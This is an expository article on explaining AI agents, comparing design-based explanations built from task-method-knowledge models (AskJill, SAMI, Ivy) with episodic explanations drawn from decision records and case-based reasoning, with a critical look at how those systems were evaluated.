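# Explaining AI agents by their design or by specific decisions, and the use of cases in explanation

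## General questions and specific questions about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that makes choices or takes actions towards a goal. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such programs understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Those people can ask general questions about what the agent is for, what it knows and how it reaches an answer, or specific questions about one thing it did. A design-based explanation answers general questions by describing the purpose, methods and knowledge that apply to all the agent's runs. An episodic explanation addresses one particular decision, using past cases or a record of that decision.

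In an invented example, a company wants to train its staff in four skills: SQL (a language for querying databases), statistics, data visualisation and Python (a programming language). An agent searches a course catalogue and scores each course by the share of the requested skills it covers. Course A covers SQL, statistics and data visualisation, so it scores 0.75. Course B covers SQL and Python, so it scores 0.50. The agent recommends Course A.

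The company's training manager might ask, "How do you choose courses?" The answer is that the agent calculates the share of the requested skills that each course covers and recommends the course with the highest share. This answer is the same for every company, and the developers could have written it before any company used the agent. Answering "Why A and not B?" requires the four skills in this request, the skills that the catalogue listed for each course, and the two scores. A manager who cares most about Python would learn from that answer that A does not teach it, which she could not learn from a description of the scoring rule.

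With an agent this simple, the specific answer is little more than the general answer plus the data from the run. Anyone who has the rule, the request and the two catalogue entries can work out 0.75 and 0.50 by hand. But the data can change after the run. If the college adds statistics to course B next week, someone who redoes the calculation will get 0.75 for both courses, a tie that did not exist when the agent ran. Most agents also do far more calculation than a single division, so even a reader who knows their design well could not reproduce it by hand.

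A real counterpart to the example is Skillsync, an agent that links companies with colleges for staff training. In *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022) describe Skillsync and AskJill, a question-answering program they embedded in it. Skillsync is more complex than the invented case. It uses machine learning, language models and matching algorithms to extract skills from job data and match them with courses. It gives each training plan an "alignment score" for how well the plan covers the training objectives the company requested. When a user asks what an alignment score is, AskJill looks up the definition and returns it. It would return the same definition whether the user's score was high or low.

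To find out what people would ask, Goel and colleagues ran five focus groups with fifteen prospective users, ten from employers and five from colleges, and extracted 52 questions. The largest group, sixteen, concerned tasks ("How do I add a competency?"), and ten concerned the process behind those tasks. None of the six categories is specifically about decisions already made; the nearest is perhaps the context of the current interaction, with eight questions. The participants were exploring a prototype, and the facilitator prompted them for questions about how to use its interface, so few of them can have had a recommendation of their own to dispute. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether users care why an agent recommended one option over another.

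### What a design account leaves out

Goel, Nandan and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of explanation in *Explanation as Question Answering based on Design Knowledge* (2022, first circulated in 2021), which describes another version of AskJill. This version answered questions about VERA, an online laboratory where learners model and simulate an ecosystem, and took its answers from VERA's 27-page User Guide. They judged that a design approach makes general-purpose explanations possible but cannot explain "specific instances of reasoning and action", and concluded that it "likely has to be complemented with an episodic approach". The Skillsync paper repeats the point almost word for word, although there AskJill worked from a TMK model, a machine-readable description of an agent's tasks, methods and knowledge. In both papers the designers are assessing their own program, and neither paper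 tests an episodic complement.

Goel and colleagues did not call the design account useless for explaining particular decisions. VERA fills in starting values for a simulation from a biological database, and AskJill can explain what each parameter means, what role it plays and how the simulation works in general. In one of their models, a learner introduces the kudzu bug to check the spread of kudzu, an invasive plant. In the simulation, the kudzu declines and a native tree, the American hornbeam, survives. A learner who understands the parameters can more easily work out why the hornbeam survived in her run, but she has to do this herself because AskJill keeps no trace of the run. Goel and colleagues suggested that a future version might keep a trace and replay it.

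A general account therefore narrows the possible explanations for a particular decision. If the course agent works as its developers designed it, the scoring rule excludes the possibility that A won because it was cheaper or because its college paid for a better position. That may be all some managers wanted to know, but it does not show which combination of covered and missing skills put A ahead in this case.

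### What "episodic" covers

The proposed complement is less definite than it looks, because people use the word "episodic" for at least three practices.

An agent can keep a record of the decision itself. The course agent would store the request, the skill lists of both courses, the scores and the choice, and would answer "Why A and not B?" from that record. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) calls for this practice, in which agents remember the options they considered, what they chose and why.

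An agent can also point to a precedent, a past case that supports the present choice. Suppose (this too is invented) that another company asked last year for SQL, statistics and data visualisation, took course A and was pleased with it. The manager may find that persuasive, and it may be decent evidence that A will suit her. But it does not explain how the agent chose A, because the agent compared two fractions and did not consult former customers. The precedent therefore offers justification but not transparency, two aims of explanation that Gates and Leake distinguish in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. Justification is understanding why the answer is a good one, and transparency is understanding how the system produced it.

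In the remaining practice, a program stores explanations and adapts an old one to a new event. Suppose the manager is puzzled that the recommended course omits Python. The program finds its explanation of an earlier case, in which a client asked for five safety certificates and got a course with four because no course in the catalogue offered all five. It replaces certificates with skills and checks the catalogue for a course that covers all four skills. If there is none, the old explanation fits. Whether it is true of the new case depends on that check, not on whether it was correct the first time. The same method can explain events that the program did not cause. SWALE, a program from the 1980s, used it to explain surprising events in the news.

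In three consecutive sentences, the 2021 paper cites works on different practices. The work by Langley and colleagues is about records. David Leake and David McSherry's introduction to a 2005 journal issue on explanation in case-based reasoning is mostly about precedents. *Explanation in Recommender Systems* (McSherry, 2005), from the same issue, proposes a case-based approach to product recommendation on the ground that it makes recommendations easier to explain and justify. *Inside Case-Based Explanation* (edited by Schank, Kass and Riesbeck, 1994) is about adapting old explanations. Goel and Murdock's 1996 work on "meta-cases", a self-citation, is about records despite its name, because a meta-case captures the steps by which a program reached its decision.

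So a developer following the advice could build any of several different things. Only the record is sure to provide what Goel and colleagues found missing, an account of a specific instance of the agent's reasoning. A precedent provides one only if the agent itself reasoned from that precedent, and an adapted explanation does so only if the program can check it against what happened.

The word is used no more consistently for agents that run on large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes episodic memory as a store of past conversations, task attempts and outcomes. Given a new task, the agent retrieves the *k* most similar episodes and places them in its context, the text that the model reads before it responds. These episodes serve as precedents to help the agent perform the new task better. An explainer could also use the store, but it could answer "Why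 A and not B?" only if the agent kept B's score when it summarised the run. A summary meant to help with future requests might well omit the rejected option.

### How case-based reasoning works

Precedents and adapted explanations both come from case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. CBR was one of the schools of AI where work on explanation continued after research on expert systems collapsed in the mid-1990s. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he saw two weeks earlier with similar symptoms. He uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide on the current ones. Similarly, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan because he remembers a company in similar trouble.

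Aamodt and Plaza divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For example, a second course agent might receive the same request but work from a case base, a collection of past training plans with their outcomes.

- Retrieve: the agent picks out the features of the request that matter (the skills, not the company's name), compares them with the stored cases and selects the best match. Here that is a company that asked for SQL, statistics, data visualisation and R, another programming language, and that took course A together with a short course in R.
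- Reuse: the agent carries the old plan over to the new request. Copying it unchanged would give the company the wrong language, so the agent adapts it and puts a short Python course in place of the one in R.
- Revise: someone or something tests the proposed plan, and the agent repairs it if it fails. The test might be a trial in the real world or the verdict of a teacher.
- Retain: the agent stores what is likely to be useful later, in this case the request, the repaired plan and how it turned out. Failures go in as well, with the reason for them, so that the agent can avoid the same mistake.

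General knowledge can support any of these steps. In medical diagnosis, it might be a model of anatomy. For the course agent, it might be the fact that R and Python serve similar purposes. Without that fact, the agent would have had no reason to swap one for the other.

This second agent uses a precedent to produce its plan. *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) opens with a two-year-old whose father asks him which way to turn at a junction. The child picks the direction they took the day before, on the way to the supermarket, and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." The remembered episode both causes the choice and explains it. A record of the second agent's decision would include the case it retrieved and the changes it made, and the manager would learn something true about the agent's reasoning from seeing that case, though not everything. Gates and Leake point out that an explanation of a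 CBR system may concern any of the four steps, so she might also ask why the agent judged those two companies similar, or why it swapped the R course for that particular Python course.

Case-based explanation covers more than explaining CBR systems. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) uses the term only for methods that use CBR to explain some other system, such as a neural network. These methods generally borrow only the retrieval step, searching the network's training data for the examples nearest to the input and showing them to the user. Whether these examples reveal anything about the network depends on how the search measures nearness. *Case-Based Explanation* (Leake, 2022) therefore classifies these explanations partly by whether case retrieval has any connection to the explained system's reasoning.

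### Why this is not the distinction between global and local explanation

Research on machine learning makes a similar distinction. Poché and colleagues define a local method as one that explains a specific decision of a model, and a global method as one that gives insight into the model's general behaviour. Design-based explanations match global ones in scope, and episodic explanations match local ones, but the terms "design-based" and "episodic" also specify where the explanation comes from.

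Suppose the developers of the first course agent kept their scoring rule secret, and an outside analyst looked for a pattern in ten thousand of its recommendations. If nearly every company asks for SQL, the analyst might report that the agent favours courses that teach SQL. This would be a global explanation and an accurate summary of the agent's output. But the design contains no such preference, so the summary would badly mislead a company that asked only for Python and statistics. The developers' description of the rule is just as general, but it comes from the design, so it holds for the unusual request too, as long as the program does what the description specifies. For an agent whose behaviour comes mostly from training, the design may specify little beyond the structure of the model and the way it learned, and a summary of observed behaviour may then be more informative. The literature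 separates these two kinds of explanation to some extent. Routledge's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* has one chapter surveying global explanations in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, and another on the work of Goel and colleagues on user guides.

Examples can also explain a model globally. Poché and colleagues describe "influential instances", the training examples that had the largest effect on a model, and note that one can identify them for the whole model or for a single prediction. Prototypes, examples that represent a class or a whole dataset, are global too. A local explanation does not have to use a past case or a stored account of the reasoning. For example, "If B had also taught statistics and data visualisation, it would have scored 1.00 and won" explains a single recommendation, and anyone who can run the scoring rule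 on an altered input can produce it.

The phrase "by design" can also cause confusion. Poché and colleagues call a model "explainable by design" when it is built so that people can follow its workings. A design-based explanation requires only that somebody has written down how the agent works, whether or not the agent was built to be easy to follow.

Gates and Leake categorised sixteen projects on explaining CBR systems and found that the field concentrated on local explanation of a single solution. They recommended work on explanations that would help users understand how a system will perform in the future. Such explanations would be general, whereas Goel and colleagues had turned to CBR to explain specific decisions. They would not necessarily need to describe the system's design, because a good global summary might help users predict its behaviour just as well.

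## Explaining an agent from a model of its design

A good summary of an agent's behaviour may let a user predict what the agent will do next, but the user may also want to know whether the agent has a good reason to do it. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s when they built expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. These programs could already explain individual decisions by replaying the rules behind them, but the replays did not show whether there were good reasons for the decisions. The case for design-based explanation grew out of this gap.

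The best-known of these programs was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to advise physicians on treating serious bacterial infections. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it checked the conditions of the rules that could identify one, asking the physician for whatever it could not work out. One rule, for instance, concluded that an organism was probably a streptococcus if it was round, grew in chains and retained a dye called the Gram stain. If MYCIN asked whether the organism grew in chains, the physician could type WHY, and the program would print this rule and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again would show the goal for which MYCIN was trying to identify the organism. The physician could also type HOW to see which rules had produced a given conclusion.

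These answers were accurate episodic explanations because MYCIN built them from the rules it had applied in that consultation. They also mattered to the intended users. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. When the Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, high-quality explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

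### What the rules did not contain

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that by April he had written an essay on why one simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule kept MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for a patient under seven. A physician who typed WHY when MYCIN prompted for the patient's age could see the rule, but not the reason for it, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. MYCIN did not need that fact to apply the rule, so nobody had put it in. A student who has only the rule cannot tell when to break it, as a physician who knows the reason might decide to do when saving a child's life matters more than stained teeth.

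Other rules had similar gaps. The rule that paired carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, did not record that the two work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Some rules also depended on an unstated strategy for ordering their conditions. A rule about meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank, but a replay of the rule would show both conditions as if they were the same sort of medical evidence.

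Clancey noticed these gaps when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He proposed representing separately the knowledge that supports a rule and the strategy that determines when to use it. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a successor to MYCIN, with the knowledge and diagnostic strategy reworked for teaching. NEOMYCIN stored its plan for diagnosis apart from its facts about diseases, so it could use the plan to explain why it asked a question, for example to identify the broad type of disease before considering specific ones.

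William Swartout reached a similar diagnosis at MIT in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). He observed that existing methods translated either a program's code or a trace of its execution into English. Such translations can adequately describe what the program does or did, but they can't be used to show why that is reasonable unless a programmer has written the justification in advance as fixed text. The programmer needs the justifying knowledge only while writing the program, and none of it has to appear in the finished code.

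*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes an automatic programmer that writes a program by refining an abstract goal into detailed steps, and records how it derived them. It draws on a domain model, which holds facts about the field, and on domain principles, which specify how to act on facts of a certain kind. Swartout used it to rebuild major portions of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. One principle was to check for any finding that increases the same danger as the drug, and to reduce the dose if it is present. The domain model contained the fact that low potassium makes such rhythms more likely. From these, the automatic programmer produced a step that checked the patient's potassium and lowered the dose if the level was low. When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN traced the step back to the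 principle and the fact, and could explain the danger as well as the calculation.

*Explaining Control Strategies in Problem Solving* (1989), by B. Chandrasekaran, Michael Tanner and John Josephson, distinguishes three things an expert system may have to explain: how the data of a case led to its decision, why the knowledge it used is sound, and why it followed the strategy it did. MYCIN's replay covered only the first. Chandrasekaran proposed describing a program by the tasks it performs, such as classifying a patient's illness, and by the methods and knowledge each task requires. This makes the strategy explicit, whereas a reader has to infer it from a list of rules.

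These arguments are the best case for design-based explanation. A decision record can be complete and still leave out the reason for every step, and more records will not supply it. Records of ten thousand consultations would have shown MYCIN withholding tetracycline from small children, but not that the reason was the drug's effect on their teeth. A design account can include the reason, and people can write and check it before the program makes its first decision. It also applies to cases nobody has yet met. Unlike MYCIN, which could replay a decision but not justify its rules, AskJill, the question-answering program from the previous section, can describe a design but has no decision to replay.

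Clancey writes that in the 1970s the MYCIN researchers thought such justifications objectively documented why a rule is correct. By 1993 he was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but do not prove it right. A reader who disagrees with a design therefore needs evidence from medicine, or whatever field the program works in, because the designers' reasons alone cannot show whether the design is right.

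### The parts of a TMK model

Goel and colleagues trace their approach to this research, in particular to the idea that explicitly representing a program's design makes it possible to explain the program's tasks, methods and knowledge. In the Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model, tasks give the "why" of an agent, methods the "how" and knowledge the "what".

*Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (Dass, Puri and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields of each part. A task has a name, a description, inputs and outputs. It also has a "given", the conditions that must hold before it starts, and a "makes", the conditions that must hold once it has succeeded. It refers to one or more methods that can accomplish it. A method is usually a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with conditions for moving from one to another. Each state can set up a subtask,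 and the subtask can have its own method, so the model can describe a complicated process at several levels of detail. The lowest level consists of tasks that the agent can accomplish directly with a piece of knowledge or a single action. The knowledge part defines the concepts and relations that tasks and methods refer to.

A small TMK model of the invented course agent could look like this:

| Part | Name | Contents |
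|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend a course | Input: the requested skills and the catalogue. Output: one course. Given: the request names at least one skill. Makes: no course in the catalogue has a higher score than the output. Method: compare by coverage. |
| Method | Compare by coverage | State 1: set up the subtask "score a course" for the next course. Stay in state 1 while unscored courses remain, then move to state 2. State 2: set up the subtask "pick the highest". If the highest score is above zero, finish; otherwise fail. |
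| Task | Score a course | Input: the requested skills and one course. Output: a score from 0 to 1. |
| Task | Pick the highest | Input: all the scored courses. Output: the course with the highest score. |
| Knowledge | Concepts and relations | Concepts: skill, course, request. Relation: a course covers a skill. Score = requested skills that the course covers ÷ requested skills. |

To answer "How do you choose courses?", an explainer finds the matching task, "recommend a course", and follows the task's reference to its method. It turns the method's states into clauses, in order, and takes the meaning of "score" from the knowledge part. The answer is: "I score every course in the catalogue by the share of your requested skills that it covers, and I recommend the course with the highest score. If no course covers any of them, I recommend nothing."

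The same model answers other questions. The answer to "What do you need from me?" comes from the inputs. The answer to "Why do you score the courses?" comes from tracing the subtask up to the method that sets it up, and then to the task the method serves, which is to find a course that no other course beats. This is much like typing WHY in MYCIN, except that the answer concerns every run instead of the current one.

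Writing the model down also shows which parts of the design are still undecided. The change to the catalogue described in the previous section would give both courses a score of 0.75, and the table does not specify which one the agent should then pick. Goel and colleagues found similar gaps while preparing the first version of AskJill, which they built for the ecology laboratory VERA. VERA's User Guide was missing definitions and parameters, which they added.

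But the table does not give a reason for ranking courses by coverage rather than, for example, by price or by how many former students passed. A TMK model has fields for goals, steps and conditions, but none for the reasons behind a rule. A developer could write those reasons into a description, but the agent would run equally well without them, as MYCIN did without any facts about teeth. TMK models therefore come closer to capturing Clancey's explicit strategy than his support knowledge or the refinement history that XPLAIN kept.

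A TMK model is also separate from the program it describes. This can be an advantage. In discussing an image classifier, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recommends that an agent have a simpler model of its own decision-making that exists only for explanation, even if it is only approximate. But someone has to write a separate model and keep it accurate.

### How a question becomes an answer

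The early versions of AskJill found the right stored answer instead of composing an explanation from a model in the way just described. Goel and colleagues follow the question "What is the reason for completing a training request?" through the version for Skillsync, the agent that links companies with colleges.

A machine-learning classifier first determines the intent of the question, which here is "goals". A set of rules then turns the question into a structured query for the goal of the task "training request", and a database returns the matching text. If AskJill's confidence is above a threshold, it rephrases the text in a conversational style and shows it to the user. Here, the answer is that a company creates a training request to describe a training need that it hopes an educational partner can address. AskJill then asks whether the answer helped and stores the reply for later training.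 In the VERA version, the confidence threshold was 97 per cent. When AskJill could not answer a question, it suggested topics it could answer questions about.

Such a program cannot invent an explanation, because people wrote all its answers in advance, but it can repeat their mistakes. In an example that Goel and colleagues print from Skillsync's task model, the text given as the inputs for a training request is identical to the goal of a training proposal, the document a college sends in response. This may be only a printing error, but if the database had the same entry, a company user who asked what she needed for her request would read what the college does after receiving it.

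The model behind this AskJill was also narrower than the full TMK design. It contained 41 terms and ten tasks, and the tasks were things users do on the site, such as clicking buttons and uploading files. Goel and colleagues left modeling Skillsync's methods, and the knowledge those methods use, for future work. AskJill could therefore tell a user what an alignment score was and how to submit a request, but its model did not describe the algorithms that matched jobs with courses.

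Language models later removed the need to store an answer for each question. In 2024, Goel's laboratory at Georgia Tech built Ask-TMK, a version for VERA. Ask-TMK classifies the question, retrieves the relevant parts of a TMK model and has a language model write an answer from them.

*Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents* (Basappa, Tekman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of process in more detail for SAMI, an agent that introduces students in large online classes to one another. SAMI reads the introductions students post in a class forum, extracts details such as location, hobbies and academic interests, and matches students who have something in common. The developers wrote a TMK model of SAMI by hand from its code and then replaced the model's logical formulas with short English descriptions.

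When a student asks a question, ChatGPT decides whether the answer lies in the model's knowledge, in its tasks and methods, in all three, or in none of them. A similarity search compares the question with the English descriptions in the chosen parts and selects the closest ones. If these include a method, the program adds the method's states and subtasks to the prompt in order. ChatGPT then writes the answer. A student who asks how SAMI finds matches can get a description of the whole process even if no developer anticipated her wording, but the developers can no longer approve each answer before a user sees it.

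### What the evaluations measured

AskJill correctly answered all 3,053 questions in VERA's training set and all 1,511 in Skillsync's. These scores are weak evidence of how it would do with new questions, because the developers had trained the classifier on these same questions. They had produced most of the VERA set, and at least part of the Skillsync set, by inserting terms from the agent's vocabulary into templates such as "What is {object}?"

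Nine real users, some of them members of the research laboratory, asked the VERA version 31 unique questions, and it answered 19 (61 per cent) correctly. Most of the 12 failures were on questions about simulation parameters, simulation properties or how to do something. Goel and colleagues counted "I do not know" as an incorrect response, so the figure does not distinguish misleading answers from cases where AskJill, which has a high confidence threshold, declined to answer.

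The Skillsync version answered 200 of the 219 questions (91 per cent) that seven users asked. Of the 19 it missed, ten were outside its subject, such as one about the weather, eight used terms that the developers had since removed from the interface, and one contained a major language error. The percentage is not directly comparable with VERA's much lower one, because it counted a question each time a user asked it, while VERA's counted each question once. Only 106 of the 219 questions were unique. If users mostly repeated the easy questions, the percentage would rise without AskJill being able to explain anything more.

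Both trials also measured AskJill on the questions that users chose to put to it, which may reflect what it seemed able to answer. The 52 questions that Goel and colleagues collected in focus groups before the Skillsync trial give a broader picture of what people wanted to know:

| Category | From companies | From colleges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raw data and information | 3 | 3 | 6 |
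| Inferred knowledge | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Context of the current interaction | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Tasks | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Process | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 52 |

AskJill covered vocabulary and tasks, which account for 18 of the 52 questions. "How do you choose courses?" would most likely belong under process, a category of ten questions that AskJill did not cover. The 91 per cent therefore supports only the conclusion that stored definitions and instructions can answer questions about definitions and instructions. It does not test whether a TMK model can explain how an agent reasons, because the part that would describe the reasoning did not yet exist.

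SAMI's evaluation comes closer to such a test. Basappa and colleagues asked it 66 questions, 57 adapted from published banks of questions about AI systems and nine written for SAMI. The developers rated 49 answers as correct, eight as partly correct and nine as incorrect. Of the correct answers, 37 were complete. The paper gives the total number of complete answers as 48, but its scores by category add up to 49.

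Six of the nine incorrect answers were to questions about SAMI's output, which the TMK model did not specify. When asked what SAMI's output meant, the program replied in effect that the model gave no specific output for this task. It made a different kind of error when asked about SAMI's limitations. It correctly answered that SAMI served only students who had opted in, but wrongly added that they had to belong to one of five specialisations. Omitting something from a design model can leave a gap in the explanation, and a language model can also turn an incidental detail into a rule that the agent does not follow.

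Basappa and colleagues also asked ten of the questions 100 times each. Two questions received the same answer every time. The others received between three and nine different answers, which were similar in meaning according to an automatic measure. They concluded that the method was precise. However, one of the two questions that always received the same answer was "What does the output of SAMI mean?", which the developers had marked as answered incorrectly. The test therefore shows that a user will probably get the same explanation each time, but not that the explanation is correct.

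In a further test, they removed the TMK model layer by layer and compared the new answers with those from the full model. The answers differed more from the originals as more layers were removed, and all but one of the differences between successive levels were statistically significant. So the TMK model influenced what ChatGPT wrote. It is less clear whether it made the answers more accurate, because the comparison used the full model's answers as the standard, including the incorrect ones.

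All these ratings came from people who knew the systems well. Developers know the code, so they are good judges of whether a description matches the design, but poor judges of whether it helps a newcomer, who cannot fill in the missing steps from memory. Basappa and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was necessary but not sufficient, and that questions from a bank may differ from the ones students would ask.

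### When the question is about one outcome

Ask-TMK's developer also rated its answers to 66 questions. The developer rated its answer to "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" as good, although Ask-TMK had retrieved only general design documents. Those documents could show that an output depends on the species in the model, the relations between them and the starting parameter values, but they could not contain the values a particular learner had chosen or the point at which one population began to fall. In the previous section's example of the invasive plant kudzu, the same answer would fit a run in which the kudzu declined and one in which it took over the forest.

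The rating shows that the developer found the answer accurate and appropriate as a description of VERA, but not that the answer explained an output. A question from the question bank is not about a particular simulation run, so nobody can check whether an explanation names the right cause. A more demanding test would use two runs with opposite results and ask raters to match each explanation to its run. If they did no better than chance, the explanations would contain nothing specific to either run.

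SAMI's test included a question of the same type, "Why am I matched with a particular student?" Over 100 repetitions, SAMI gave four answers that were close in meaning. This consistency seems desirable only if the question is about matching in general. If two students ask about different classmates, and one shares a hobby with her match while the other shares a city, the correct answers should differ. Basappa and colleagues write that the self-model limits SAMI to questions about its general structure, processes and functions, and that "Why was I matched/not matched with student X?" would require episodic knowledge.

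Goel and colleagues' reply to the charge of generality, as the previous section noted, is that a design account still helps a user to work out a specific decision. The small TMK model shows how much this can amount to. Its "makes" condition holds for every run that ends successfully. If the agent recommended course A, then no course in the catalogue scored higher, so it follows that

score(A) ≥ score(B).

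A manager can derive this without any record of the run, though she cannot derive the two scores from it.

The strength of this reply depends on the agent. The course agent has one criterion and a simple formula, so its design explains much about each decision. SAMI is designed to match students who share one or more similarities. A student who learns this can infer that she has something in common with her match, which she probably assumed already. In VERA, many parameters interact during a simulation, so knowing the general mechanism may help an experienced ecologist much more than a beginner.

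Users may also ask fewer questions about particular decisions than this discussion suggests. When Basappa and colleagues made the self-explanation program available in two online courses, SAMI had already sent matches to students who had opted in. Eleven students asked 20 questions in the first two weeks. They asked what SAMI stood for, how it was implemented and who else enjoyed hiking, and several tried to get it to print the contents of its own model. Nobody asked why SAMI had matched them with someone, although some of these students, unlike the participants in the Skillsync focus groups, may have had a recommendation of their own to question.

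This is still weak evidence. The forum thread offered two example questions, which may have influenced what people asked, and students might not want to discuss a match in front of the whole class. The paper does not say how many of the eleven had received a match. Seven students said the answers were clear and improved their understanding of SAMI. One wrote that an answer "does not improve my understanding of SAMI's decision making or knowledge base", the kind of understanding that a model of tasks, methods and knowledge is supposed to provide.

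### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Adaptable Social AI Agents*, by Manuel Preston de Miranda and colleagues (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*), describes a later version of SAMI that also answers questions about individual matches. This version sorts questions into static and dynamic ones. It answers static questions, such as what kind of data SAMI learns from, with the TMK model as before. For a dynamic question, such as "Why was I matched with student x?", it replaces names with placeholders and uses a language model to classify the question as one about the student herself, her relation to another student, other possible matches or someone else's private information. It then looks up relevant facts, such as the interests two students share, in the graph of student data, and the language model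 turns them into an answer.

The developers tested 25 questions, and every answer was rated correct and complete, though the paper does not name the raters. The test used a sandbox with posts from members of the research team instead of a class of students. Preston de Miranda and colleagues define "episodic" as the derivational trace of a decision, which is a decision record in the sense used here. Yet the process they describe retrieves facts about the students, not the steps of the matching algorithm. If two students shared a city, a hobby and a course, and the algorithm matched them because of the city, an answer could correctly list all three similarities from the graph without identifying the city as the reason for the match. The addition makes SAMI's answers specific, but they may not report how SAMI reached its decision.

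Most of the laboratory's recent work with TMK models has a different purpose. Ivy, an AI coach for an online course on artificial intelligence, uses them to explain the skills the course teaches. Each model describes how to carry out a procedure such as planning, not how Ivy works. *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI* (2025) justifies this use on the grounds that links between tasks and methods show which goal each step serves, and the sequence of states shows how one step leads to the next. A general account of an agent has to convey the same two things, so Ivy offers some evidence on whether the format works.

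A later Ivy paper, *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (2025), compares two kinds of model behind the coach. Its example is the question "How do we safely return a guard?", from a planning puzzle. With a fully structured TMK model, Ivy retrieves the entry for returning a guard and its method, including the conditions for each step and the state that counts as success. The language model writes a long draft within these limits and then shortens it to five to seven sentences. With a basic version of the model, Ivy would also recognise the question as relevant, but it could not determine which steps are permitted because the model has no formal states or conditions. The structure of a design model therefore helps the program both find relevant content and restrict what the language model writes.

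Getting that structure right still takes a person. Dass and colleagues had a language model draft TMK models of 23 skills from course materials, which cut the time an expert needed per model from between six and seven hours to about two. Every draft, including one more on naming chemical compounds, followed the required format. But on average only 45 per cent of tasks in the drafts were linked to a method that could accomplish them, compared with 95 per cent after experts revised the models. For an unlinked task, an explainer would have the goal but no account of how to reach it. Passing a format check is therefore weak evidence that a design model can be used to answer "how" questions. When they published, Dass and colleagues had made the full set of models available to 115 learners in spring 2026 and were still assessing whether Ivy's explanations improve learning.

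By 2026, Ivy's answers had consistently done better than those of standard language-model baselines, though again in evaluations by its developers. The newest of these papers, *From Explanation to Diagnosis* (2026), addresses a remaining limit. A TMK model of a skill contains only the correct procedure and no mistaken beliefs, so Ivy could not tell one learner's error from another's. The paper proposes a second model to make the coach aware of missteps. The same limit applies when a TMK model describes an agent. If a bug made the course agent pick the course with the lowest score, an explanation based on its design model would still say that it recommends the course with the highest.

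## Explaining a decision from a record of how it was made

A record of the run would expose that bug. If the course agent had stored its scores and its choice, the record would show that the agent scored course A at 0.75 and course B at 0.50, but recommended course B. The main argument for explaining an agent from its own records is that they are evidence of what it did, whereas a design model describes what it should do.

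In the original example, where the agent works properly, a useful record of the decision could look like this:

| Stored item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | SQL, statistics, data visualisation, Python |
| Options considered | Course A: SQL, statistics, data visualisation. Course B: SQL, Python |
| Scores | A: 3/4 = 0.75. B: 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Choice | Course A |
| Reason | No other course scored as high |
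| Missing from the choice | Python |

An explainer can answer "Why A and not B?" almost directly from these entries: "A covers three of the four skills you asked for and B covers two, but A does not teach Python." The answer would stay the same if the catalogue later changed, because the record keeps the entries the agent used.

The argument is stronger for agents that work unobserved for long periods. Langley and colleagues use the example of a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then reports to a human supervisor and answers questions about it. They also mention minefields, the ocean and space, where there may be no human witness. The supervisor may fully understand the robot's design and still not know why it abandoned one goal for another during a particular mission.

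### What the agent must store

Langley and colleagues call the ability to explain one's decisions "explainable agency" and divide it into four abilities. Suppose the course agent plans a year of training. It books course A for the spring and a short Python course for the summer. The college then cancels the Python course, so the agent books an online one instead.

The agent must first be able to explain which options it considered when planning, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. Here it might answer that it expected course B to leave two skills untaught. It must also be able to report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants, and connect those actions to its goals and plans. If events departed from the plan, it must be able to explain how they did and how it responded. When asked, it should suggest what would have been better in hindsight and what it would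 have done in other circumstances. It must put all this in terms people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever format it uses internally.

Langley and colleagues argue that an agent needs three elements to support these abilities. The first is a way to represent its options, selections and criteria, as well as the world it acts in. The second is an episodic memory of the states, actions and values it considered while planning, what happened when it acted, and any surprise that made it change the plan. This memory must include the reasons for preferring some alternatives to others. The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of the memory and report it in understandable language. Langley and colleagues compare the memory to the "think-aloud protocols" that the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems, except that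 the agent stores its commentary for later.

In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities, and their paper is a proposal. They were optimistic because methods for planning, monitoring, question answering and episodic memory already existed separately.

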